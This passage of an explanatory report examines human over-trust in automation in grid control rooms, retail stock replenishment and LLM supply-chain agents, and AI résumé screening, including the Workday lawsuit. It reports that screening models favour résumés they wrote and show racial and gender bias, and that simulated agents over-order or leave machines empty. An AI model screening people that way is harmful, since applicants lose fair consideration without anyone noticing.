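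An explanation can be clear and accurate in every detail and still support an unsafe decision. In the example of the city with two lines, an assistant might write that each line is at 60% of its limit and that there is ample margin for the evening. The 60% figure is correct, but someone would see the problem only by recalculating with one line removed. The other line would then have to carry 120 MW, which is 20 MW over its limit.

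An engineer can do that sum in their head for two lines. On a real grid, losing one line changes the flow on many others, in proportions that depend on the electrical properties of every path, so even an expert can't work it out by reading an explanation. Trashchenkov argues that a second language model that only reads the explanation can't detect such errors either, and that only recalculating the proposed solution reveals them.

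The weaker models in his test made mistakes of this kind. One reported a short-circuit current a thousand times too small. An engineer who used that figure to choose a circuit breaker could install one that can't interrupt a real fault. Other models proposed schedules that would have charged or discharged a battery beyond its limits.

Recalculation is a good way to catch these mistakes, and it is easier than checking a medical diagnosis. A control room can run a language model's proposal through conventional grid software before anyone sees it, and reject any plan that breaks a limit. This check doesn't help if the model used the wrong data or left out a failure that nobody thinks to test.

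### Outages so far, and the engineers' reply

No official investigation appears to have attributed a power outage to over-trust in AI. This is more reassuring than the lack of reported harm from AI triage, because a large blackout is obvious and usually leads to a detailed inquiry. But there would probably be no inquiry if over-trust only used up some reserve, or left the grid breaking the N-1 rule for an hour in which nothing failed. The use of AI in control rooms is also too limited for the lack of such findings to be much evidence about the newer tools.

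Engineers can reply that one person's over-trust or one wrong output should not be enough to cause a blackout. The Task Force describes the industry's "defense in depth", which means several layers of protection. Planners study the grid from years ahead down to the current hour. Operators prepare for the worst single failure, keep spare generation and transmission capacity, and try to contain small problems quickly. Critical equipment has backups. NERC certifies control room staff, and operators practise simulated emergencies. NERC's reliability standards were voluntary in 2003, but US law has since made them mandatory.

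These protections greatly reduce the risk from a single AI error. If a forecast is 300 MW too low, the reserve can cover the shortfall, and if an assistant recommends a dangerous switching operation, a conventional calculation can reveal the overload. Patients who consult a chatbot have no similar protection.

The layers work better when they fail separately. In 2003, the alarm software was still frozen when the backup computer took it over, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. MISO received its own signals that equipment had tripped, but its staff missed them, partly because they had to look up which line each signal referred to. FirstEnergy's operators did not know about each failure, so they could not prepare for the next.

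AI could create new ways for one error to affect several layers. Suppose a control room uses one AI demand forecast to schedule its power stations, to decide how much reserve to hold and to choose which failures to study. If the forecast is too low, the reserve will be too small and the studies will assume lighter loads than the lines will carry. The operator might trust the three results more because they agree, although all three contain the same error.

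Even a recalculation can contain the same mistake as the answer it is supposed to check. In one of Trashchenkov's tasks, all three agents correctly located a fault, but an error in the scoring program caused it to mark them wrong. The program had passed its own tests because the reference solution used the same faulty code. If a control room had used that program as its safety check, an operator who trusted it would have rejected the right answer and sent a repair crew to the wrong section of line.

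## How over-trust works in supply chains

In supply chains, people over-trust automated ordering mainly by assuming that the stock records it uses are correct. A wrong record can leave a shelf empty for weeks without setting off an alarm. Planners trust sales forecasts much less, and they often change ones they should have left alone.

### How software reorders stock

Replenishment software repeats the same steps for every product in every shop, often daily:

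1. It updates the stock record by adding deliveries and subtracting checkout sales.
2. It forecasts how much customers will buy before a new delivery could arrive.
3. It adds safety stock, a reserve in case sales are higher than expected or the delivery is late. The total is the reorder point.
4. If the recorded stock, plus anything already on order, is at or below the reorder point, it sends an order.

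*Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems* (Kang and Gershwin, 2004) simulates a shop that sells about 10 units of a product a day and waits three days for deliveries. The shop expects to sell 30 units in that time and keeps 11 as safety stock, so it reorders when its stock falls to 41. With accurate records, it loses only 0.5% of sales.

AI is usually used in the second step, where a machine-learning model can replace a simpler forecast. It doesn't improve the stock record in the first step, which is only bookkeeping. If a thief takes a packet, or a cashier scans one yoghurt twice instead of scanning two different flavours, the record will be wrong until somebody counts the shelf.

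### When the record shows 12 units and the shelf holds none

Suppose a product sells two units a day and deliveries take three days. With two units of safety stock, the reorder point is 8 units. The record shows 12 units, but theft and damage have emptied the shelf. Because 12 is above 8, the software sends no order. Nobody can buy the product, so the record stays at 12.

The software then lowers its forecast. In this illustration, each day's forecast is 80% of the previous one plus 20% of the previous day's sales, which are zero.

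| Illustration | Units on record | Units on shelf | Forecast sales per day | Reorder point | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 12 | 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | None |
| Day 2 | 12 | 0 | 1.6 | 6.8 | None |
| Day 5 | 12 | 0 | 0.8 | 4.5 | None |
| Day 10 | 12 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.8 | None |

Each day, the software gets further from placing an order. A well-designed forecast leaves out days when a product was out of stock, but the record shows 12 units, so the software treats these as ordinary days when nobody wanted it. The forecast also appears to improve, because its measured error falls from two units on day 1 to 0.3 on day 10. A planner who judged the software by its forecast errors would have reason to trust it more.

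A customer who finds the shelf empty buys something else or leaves, and the checkout records no missed sale. The planner's data show a slow-selling product with plenty of stock. Automated mistakes that produce transactions are easier to spot. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a pricing failure that put thousands of products on sale at £0.01 and cost small sellers up to £100,000, but those sellers could see from their orders what had gone wrong.

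A careful planner could still spot the empty shelf from the lack of sales, but this takes longer for products that sell slowly. If customers arrive at random and buy two units a day on average, the chance of a day without a sale is about 14%, and the chance of three in a row is about 0.25%. If they buy one unit a week on average, the chance of a week without a sale is about 37%, and the planner would have to wait three weeks for the chance of no sales to fall to 5%.

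### How often records are wrong

Stock records in retail are often wrong. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) found that 65% of nearly 370,000 records from 37 shops of one retailer were inaccurate. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) found almost the same share in 11 shops of a British grocer, where 39% of records overstated the stock and 25% understated it. An understated record leads to needless orders, but these leave extra goods that someone can find.

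Most of the grocer's errors were small, and a small error may never stop an order, but errors accumulate. When Kang and Gershwin ran their simulated shop for a year without a stock count, unrecorded losses equal to 1% of demand made it miss 17% of its sales. With losses of 2.4%, it missed more than half. Real shops probably do better, because staff walk past the shelves and can correct a record. According to Rekik and colleagues, DeHoratius and Raman estimated from their own simulation that frozen orders cost about 1% of sales, and thought the true figure was higher.

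A field test suggests that the sales lost to wrong stock records can be much higher. Rekik and colleagues had one shop count all its stock and compared it with a similar shop that did not. Over the next two months, the count raised sales by about 11%. The whole gain came from products whose records had overstated the stock. Products with accurate records showed no gain, so tidier shelves were probably not the reason. The 11% is uncertain because the test covered only one pair of shops, but the pattern is consistent with wrong records having held back orders.

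### How orders amplify errors

A wholesaler that sees only a shop's orders cannot easily tell a forecasting error from a change in what customers want. Suppose customers buy 100 cases a week, and the shop keeps two weeks of forecast sales in stock. The wholesaler does the same, using the shop's latest order as its forecast. Each orders enough to replace what it has just sold and to bring its stock to two weeks of its latest forecast.

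In week 2, the shop's software wrongly raises its forecast to 110 cases. The shop's stock target rises from 200 to 220, so it orders 100 + 20 = 120 cases. The wholesaler treats 120 as the new level of demand, so its target rises from 200 to 240 and it orders 120 + 40 = 160 cases from the factory.

| Illustration | Customers buy | Shop's forecast | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
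| Week 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Week 2 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 160 |
| Week 3 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Week 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| Week 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The shop corrects its forecast after a week, but the factory's orders still swing from 160 to nothing and then to 140. Economists call it the bullwhip effect when swings in orders grow along the chain. It also happens when companies order in large batches or order more than they need because they fear a shortage.

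Both companies have done their arithmetic correctly, but the wholesaler has over-trusted the order as a sign of what customers want. Its planner could have avoided the problem by looking at the shop's sales. If the planner can't see those sales, the swing isn't over-reliance in the narrow sense, because nothing on the screen would have revealed the error.

### When planners override the forecast

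The evidence often suggests that planners rely too little on forecasting software. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company's subsidiary and a maker of cleaning products. Software produced the forecasts, and staff adjusted 75% of them on average and 91% at the food company.

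Outside the retailer, these overrides reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points, so accepting every forecast would have been less accurate. Large adjustments helped more than small ones, probably because people make a large change only when they have important information that the software lacks. Downward adjustments helped more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, such as raising a forecast from 600 to 650 when sales were 580.

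Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if staff had made only the downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by over 20 points instead of 3.6. They blame optimism, especially about promotions, as they and their colleagues also do in a later journal article on the research (2009). The measure may exaggerate the contrast, because a forecast can be 300% too high but never more than 100% too low.

The retailer's upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin consider this comparison unfair because the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover almost any level of demand, rather than the most likely sales. But they note that colleagues could easily have mistaken the adjusted numbers for sales forecasts.

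The retailer's four forecasters were responsible for more than 26,000 forecasts a week. They adjusted about 8% of them, or over 500 per person, and left some 24,000 unchanged. People with that workload can override too many of the forecasts they look at and still miss serious errors in the rest.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured how merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool affected profit, rather than forecast error, at a car-parts retailer. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A growing product has a short sales history for a tool to learn from, so a merchant's own knowledge may be more useful there.

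Both studies predate today's AI, and planners may respond differently to a forecast that comes with a fluent explanation. The studies still support generally deferring to a good system, except in cases a company can identify in advance, such as new products and events missing from the sales history.

### AI agents that manage stock

Language-model agents can now take over both the forecast and the planner's job. In the best simulations they outperform people or simple rules, but their results vary so widely that a company could easily over-trust them after one good trial.

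Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, tested AI agents in the Beer Game, a classic management exercise. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order every week, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The agents played a 25-week game 30 times, with the same customer demand each time.

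| Model, without special instructions or limits | Average total cost | Highest cost in 30 games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 |

Qwen-3 4B's average cost was 77% below that of student teams, and GPT-5 mini's was 33% below, which puts the students' average between 5,900 and 6,900. Qwen's worst game therefore cost less than half as much as the average student game, while GPT-5 mini's worst cost considerably more than the average student game. Comparing the agents' worst games with the students' worst would be a fairer test of reliability.

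Qwen's orders varied little from game to game at the retailer but much more at the distributor and factory, and the variation grew over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this the "agent bullwhip". Asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not solve the problem. Long and colleagues conclude that the model lacked a stable ordering policy, for instance because it overreacted to unfilled orders. So a manager who asked an agent the same question several times and got the same answer would have little reason to trust it more.

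Two simple measures reduced costs. A fixed budget that stopped agents from placing huge orders cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%, and giving agents the current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Agents may also order more steadily than people. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that language-model agents reproduced the bullwhip effect, but their orders varied much less than those of human players.

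A harder test involves many products and a longer period. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a single simulated vending machine, and even the best model sometimes failed badly after a mistake such as treating an order as delivered before it had arrived. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave newer agents 20 machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan for 180 simulated days. It based customer demand on real sales records and compared the agents with a conventional program that followed fixed rules for ordering, restocking and pricing.

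All 15 runs, three for each of five models, ended with more money than they started with. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with average assets of 309,000 yuan and beat the rule-based program's 211,000 in every run. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000 yuan and lost to the program in every run. Kimi K3 was the least consistent, with an average of 92,000 yuan and a standard deviation of 42,000. In one run, it ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times. One of those products had recorded no sales in that period and the warehouse already held 2,158 units of it, but Kimi K3 ordered another 80.

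Claude Sonnet 5.5 shows how an agent could earn trust it doesn't deserve. It wasted the least stock of the five models, set prices closest to the best available for the goods on its shelves, and made the most gross profit for each yuan tied up in stock. A manager who looked only at those figures would have ranked it best. But its machines were completely empty on 25% of machine-days, and its final assets averaged just 103,000 yuan. Empty machines have no stock to waste, and Shi and colleagues hid unmet demand from the agents, much as a real shop's records don't show it to managers.

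### Medicines, food and hospital supplies

These studies measured sales, costs and forecast errors, so they offer almost no evidence on whether over-trust in automated ordering has harmed people. The same mechanism could still operate where mistakes do more harm.

Suppose a hospital's record shows 12 vials of a common painkiller, but the shelf is empty. A nurse whose patient needs the drug will probably discover this within hours and tell the pharmacy, so the hospital learns of an unmet need that a supermarket would miss. But if the missing vials are an antidote that the hospital uses twice a year, months without use are normal. A better forecast would not reveal the error, and the record could stay wrong until a poisoned patient arrives.

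Kang and Gershwin tested a remedy in which the shop resets its stock record to zero whenever a normally popular product has a day without sales. That rule would trigger a new order for the antidote almost every day, because most days nobody uses it. Somebody has to count the stock of rarely used medicines by hand instead.

Fresh food is vulnerable because it spoils, so shops keep little of it and rely on frequent deliveries. In Kang and Gershwin's simulation, faster deliveries made wrong records more harmful, because the shop held less safety stock and the software stopped ordering sooner. When deliveries arrived instantly, unrecorded losses of 1% left about three quarters of demand unmet over the year. Rekik and colleagues also found that records were less accurate for perishable goods. Their count shows, however, that a shop can recover much of the loss by checking.

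## How over-trust works in hiring

In hiring, over-trust does the most harm to applicants nobody looks at, such as those far down a ranked list. Recruiters may also follow a poor recommendation about someone whose résumé they have open. But recruiters without AI also make biased and mistaken choices, and some AI tools appear to do better.

### From advert to shortlist

Suppose a woman who has run a hospital's supply office for nine years applies to be a logistics manager at a large company. Her application could go through six stages, though many employers automate only some of them.

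| Stage | What the software does | Does a person see her? |
|---|---|---|
| Advert | Chooses who sees the vacancy | No |
| Résumé parsing | Copies her jobs, dates and skills into a database | No |
| Knock-out rules | Rejects anyone who fails a fixed requirement, such as a licence | Usually not |
| Ranking | Scores how well she matches the job | Only if she ranks high enough |
| Recorded or AI-led interview | Asks questions and sometimes scores the answers | Only if a recruiter watches it or reads the transcript |
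| Shortlist | Shows the recruiter names, scores and summaries | Yes |

An error early in the hiring process can decide the outcome. If the advertising system predicts that people like a given candidate rarely click on logistics jobs, it may never show her the vacancy, and the employer will have no record of her. If she does apply, the parser may misread her two-column résumé and record two years of experience instead of nine. A rule that requires five years then rejects her within minutes, because it works as the employer intended but uses a wrong record.

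Now suppose the parser reads her résumé correctly, but 1,000 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 140. The software ranks her 300th, perhaps because she wrote "procurement" where the advert says "sourcing". The recruiter will not read her application, although nobody has decided to reject her. The recruiter can still overrule the ranking among the top 140 applicants, but the ranking alone eliminates the other 860.

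Labels can have the same effect as ranks. Many large employers handle applications with software from Workday, which offers a feature that compares an applicant's skills with the job posting. The feature labels the match strong, good, fair, low, pending or "unable to score", according to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). A recruiter who looks only at the strong and good matches also leaves out people the software could not assess.

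It is unclear how many employers work this way. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports that 90% of US employers use AI to sort and rank applicants. But a survey in eWeek's *Stanford Study* found that only 43% of organisations used AI anywhere in human resources in 2025. The two figures are probably based on different samples and definitions of AI.

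### When recruiters see a recommendation

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. That review protects applicants only if the reviewer would overrule a bad AI recommendation, so the researchers tested whether people do.

The experiment had 528 participants and used 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the résumés had closely matched work histories. Two of these belonged to white men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Names and memberships in student and heritage groups signaled each man's race.

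Each participant did one round without AI and three with a simulated AI, which was neutral in one, moderately biased in another and severely biased in the third. The researchers set the moderate bias by measuring how often real language models preferred white candidates, then copying or reversing those rates. In the severely biased round, the AI recommended candidates of only one race.

| Simulated AI, white and Black candidates | Recommendations favouring white candidates, high-status jobs | Same, low-status jobs |
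|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 50% |
| Moderate bias, as in real models | 83.5% | 83% |
| Moderate bias, reversed | 16.5% | 17% |
| Severe bias, matching US stereotypes | 100% | 0% |
| Severe bias, against US stereotypes | 0% | 100% |

Without AI, or with a neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the AI was biased, their choices came close to matching its recommendations, whichever group it favoured. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that participants followed even the severely biased AI about 90% of the time.

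Experience with hiring or using AI made no clear difference, and neither did participants' own beliefs about race and status. Their opinions of the AI did matter, but it could still sway people who thought its recommendations were poor or unimportant. Taking an implicit association test first raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job by up to 13%. The test uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. HR Dive describes the 13% increase as a 13% drop in bias, which is a different quantity.

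Most participants could not have recognised the bias, although their choices look like over-reliance. The matched candidates were equally suitable, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie. An unbiased AI that picked two of the four at random would choose two of the same race a third of the time, so a single round of screening revealed very little. A recruiter who used the same tool for months could find the pattern, but only by counting how often it recommended candidates of each race. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that human review lets bias through than that people ignore mistakes they can see. It also involved no real vacancies, and a recruiter who has to work with the new employee might read more carefully.

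In an experiment reported in *Check the Box!*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) asked people to select applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants who examined the underlying information more thoroughly chose more suitable applicants. A warning that the system could make errors led people to check more, but a reminder that they were responsible for the decision did not. This is a small piece of evidence that making people accountable is not enough to make them careful.

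The European Union's AI Act takes an approach similar to the warning that worked, requiring providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that this duty falls on providers, although the bias also depends on how the organisation using the system arranges the work. They add that automation bias is hard to prove when nobody can establish what the unbiased decision would have been. Hiring is a clear example, because several applicants may be equally suitable.

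Recruiters may also rely on a system they do not trust. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research suggesting that even experienced recruiters who say they are sceptical of AI may accept its feedback when its recommendations are inconsistent.

### Which applicants the models favour

To judge how much to trust a screening tool, recruiters need to know what kinds of mistakes it makes. Researchers usually test language models by changing only the name on a résumé. They consistently find that names can affect the result, but their findings differ on who benefits.

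In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that measure how closely a résumé matches a job description: E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. According to the University of Washington, the models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. They never favoured names associated with Black men over names associated with white men. The percentages are shares of statistical comparisons between groups, so they do not mean that a white applicant beats an equally qualified Black applicant 85% of the time.

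Later audits of chatbots found a different pattern. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An and colleagues (2025) had five models score résumés: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Among candidates with similar qualifications, the models tended to score women higher and Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. Even a gap that small could affect many people if a large employer screens every applicant with the same model.

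In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested several models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found a bias in favour of Black candidates and women. Simple instructions to avoid discrimination worked in plain tests but failed when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups.

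Models that do the same task can also be biased in different directions. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), a study by researchers at the University of Illinois and Ahmedabad University, gave several small open models real job adverts from India and asked each to choose between a man and a woman. Most models favoured men. Ministral chose the woman in about 1% of cases, while Gemma chose her in about 87%.

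An employer therefore cannot rely on an audit of a different model, or of the same model with different instructions. A recruiter who has read that AI discriminates against women might add a few points to every woman's score, which would make the bias worse if the tool already favoured women. These models are old by now, and newer ones may behave differently.

Some models are also more likely to select résumés that they wrote. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested models including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. A recruiter would struggle to notice this bias because the shortlisted résumés would look well written and relevant. Simple changes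 to the screening process cut the bias by more than half.

Stanford HAI reports on a study of AI screening in real use, which tests with invented applicants cannot show. The study followed 3.4 million people who made 4 million applications to 150 employers, all screened by one vendor's AI. For each application, the vendor sent the employer a label of "recommend" or "do not recommend". The researchers applied the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use to flag possible discrimination. The rule flags a position if the tool recommends one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most-recommended group.

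By this test, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied for a position where the tool disadvantaged their group. If the tool had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most-favoured group, another 40,000 of their applications would have advanced, or about 1% of all applications in the study.

When the researchers pooled all the positions, the problem no longer showed up in the results. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 20% and 40% for finance jobs. If each group applies in equal numbers for the two kinds of job, the tool recommends 40% of both groups overall, even though a Black applicant for a finance job is half as likely to be recommended as a white applicant. An employer that saw only the pooled figure would have good reason to trust the tool, and a bias audit of the kind New York City requires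 could fail to reveal the problem if it pooled jobs this way.

The four-fifths rule detects unequal rates but can't show whether the decisions were wrong. The groups may have differed in experience or qualifications, and the study did not measure how well anyone would have done the job. Its data also predate ChatGPT, as eWeek points out, so they describe an earlier kind of screening model. The study still has an advantage over the audits, because it used real applications and the labels went to real employers.

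### When software does better than recruiters

Recruiters were biased long before they had AI. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The participants in the University of Washington experiment showed no such preference when they chose without AI. They may have been fairer than typical recruiters, or the references to race on the résumés may have made them more careful.

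Software can reduce this bias. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) describes a field study by Pisanelli in which a simple language model screened résumés for an employer. The gap between the rates at which men and women were invited to interview was almost two-thirds smaller than when recruiters screened by hand. An employer that rejected the software for fear of bias would have kept the more biased process.

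People can also make worse choices by overriding a test. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a computer-scored job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. If those managers had mostly been acting on good private information, their hires should have stayed longer. The test was much simpler than today's AI, but the study is some of the best evidence of under-reliance in hiring because it is based on how long people stayed in the job.

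The largest test of AI interviews also had good results. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel report a field experiment with a recruitment firm that was filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still in the job after 30 days, although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% chose the AI.

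The retention figure counts people as a share of all applicants, so it rises when more applicants are hired, even if each is no more likely to stay. Starts rose by 18% and people still employed after a month by 17%, so each new employee was about as likely to stay as before. The AI interviews still benefited the company, which found more workers, and the extra people it hired.

In the experiment, the AI asked the questions, and its interviews drew out more information relevant to the job. Human recruiters then read or listened to the interviews and made every hiring decision, so the experiment also does not show that employers should defer to an AI's judgement of applicants. This division of work avoids much of the danger in ranking, because a person still considers each applicant who gets an interview. It may work less well for senior jobs, where employers look for qualities that a standard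 set of questions does not reveal.

Selective labels limit all of this evidence, because employers can observe job performance only for the applicants they hire. A system can choose good employees and still reject many applicants who would have been just as good, and the performance data would not show it.

### Mobley v. Workday

In the best-known lawsuit over AI screening, the central issue is whether a software company can be liable when employers act on its scores. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and that employers rejected him every time. His main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group, whether or not anyone intended it.

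According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Mobley says he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. A rejection at that hour suggests that no person read his application, but it doesn't show what rejected him, which could have been an AI score or a knock-out rule set by the employer.

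That difference matters in law. Judge Rita Lin has said that if Workday's software only applied an employer's own criteria, it would be like a spreadsheet, and Workday would not be liable as the employer's agent. But in July 2024 she let the case go ahead because Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software did more than that by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. She gave the example of a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so if the law did not cover the vendor, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

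Workday denies that its tools discriminate. A spokesperson told ITPro in *'The claims in the suit are false'* that "our customers maintain full control of their hiring process" and that the technology looks only at job qualifications. Workday also told the court that it does not recommend applicants or screen them out.

In May 2025 Lin rejected that last argument in a preliminary ruling. She wrote that an applicant who received a "low" skills score, for example, could count as someone whom Workday had declined to recommend. The ruling allowed applicants aged 40 and over to learn of the case and join the age claim as a group. To be part of the group, a person must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, that the result was not a recommendation to hire, and that the employer received that result or the software rejected them automatically.

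At this stage the judge considered only whether the allegations were substantial enough to notify other applicants, and Workday pointed out that the ruling relied on allegations rather than evidence (Duffy, 2025, *Lawsuit claims discrimination by Workday's hiring tech prevented people over 40*). She held that whether the AI puts older applicants at a disadvantage is a question common to the group, however much weight each employer gives its recommendations. She did not decide whether the tools are biased or how far recruiters trust the scores.

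Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications on its platform during the relevant period. That number includes rejections by employers that never turned on an AI feature, so it is a poor measure of how many people the AI affected.

On 22 June 2026, Lin let claims under California law proceed even for applicants and jobs outside the state, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law, Morse reports in *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit* (2026). In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability.

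Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. One opposes the new classes, which Workday says could include millions of people. The other asks Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of them, there is no evidence that its AI scored their applications. Lin had not ruled on that request as of mid-November, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). A hearing on both motions is due on 9 March 2027.

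Workday argues that its AI was not responsible, partly because the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed AI features and from nearly 500 that had not. This shows little, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. It would be good evidence for Workday if older applicants did equally badly at both kinds of employer, but checking that requires comparing the rates at which older and younger applicants advanced with and without the AI.

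Nobody appears to have made that comparison yet. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include applicants' ages, and that their expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on what caused the rejections. In 2025 Lin suggested that the parties could estimate age from details such as graduation year when deciding whom to notify. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

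## Why the resulting harm goes unrecorded

When hiring software wrongly rejects a good applicant, the employer never finds out and the applicant can seldom prove it. Unrecorded harm like this appears in no incident report, performance figure or complaint. In other settings people could observe the outcome, but it may come late, look like bad luck, be hidden in an average or be recorded as a human decision. Regulators also designed most incident reporting for sudden, visible accidents.

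### Outcomes nobody observes

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs at a company, and 200 of the applicants would do the work well. A screening tool passes 100 applicants, and the company hires them all.

| Illustration: 1,000 applicants | Suitable | Not suitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Rejected | 140 | 760 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The employer sees that 60% of its new staff do well. Hiring at random would have given 20%, so the tool is clearly useful. But the employer never learns that it turned away 140 suitable people. With only 100 places, even a perfect tool would have rejected 100 suitable people, so the tool's errors account for the other 40.

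Suppose 40 of an employer's 100 hires prove unsuitable. If the employer knew it had plenty of suitable applicants, it could work out that 40 more of them could have been hired, but not which ones. Suppose also that half of the suitable applicants are over 50. One tool might pick 30 suitable people from each age group, while another picks 60 suitable younger people and no suitable older people. Both have a success rate of 60%. The employer might notice that it had hired few older people, but its records could not show whether the older applicants were less suitable.

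*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this difficulty with bail decisions. A defendant can fail to appear in court only if a judge releases them, so court records cannot show whether an algorithm would be right to release someone a judge kept in jail. Lenders have the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing credit models only on approved applicants misstates how accurate and fair the models are for all applicants.

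Researchers can estimate some of the missing outcomes, but every method depends on an assumption that may be false. Lakkaraju and colleagues start with a lenient judge, who releases more defendants, so more outcomes are known. They take the defendants this judge released and have the algorithm detain the riskiest until the share released matches a stricter judge's. They then compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear in court with the stricter judge's results. The comparison is fair only if both judges get similar defendants, for example because the court assigns cases at random. The method also can't assess anyone whom even the most lenient judge would detain.

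Another method uses the results of accepted people to estimate how similar people who were rejected would have done. This assumes that the two groups have no unrecorded differences, and that every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a single answer only under assumptions of this kind. Where the decision-maker may have seen something the algorithm did not, it derives a range of possible answers.

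Expert judgment can also fill in for missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using cases that experts consistently decide the same way. This works if their consistency comes from expertise, but if recruiters consistently reject a group out of prejudice, the method would treat that prejudice as expertise. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) instead has clinicians guess what would have happened to neurological patients whose outcomes are uncertain, and keeps those guesses separate from known outcomes.

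Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, used three methods to study applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Among applicants the company had interviewed, the scores from the researchers' algorithms predicted who would get hired, while the recruiters' preferences hardly did. For applicants who weren't interviewed, they estimated outcomes from similar applicants. By these estimates, the company would have hired 32% of the people chosen by a conventional algorithm, compared with 10% of those chosen by recruiters. The company assigned applicants to résumé screeners at random. Applicants who got past strict screeners did no better than those who got past lenient ones, which suggests that the screeners had little useful private information.

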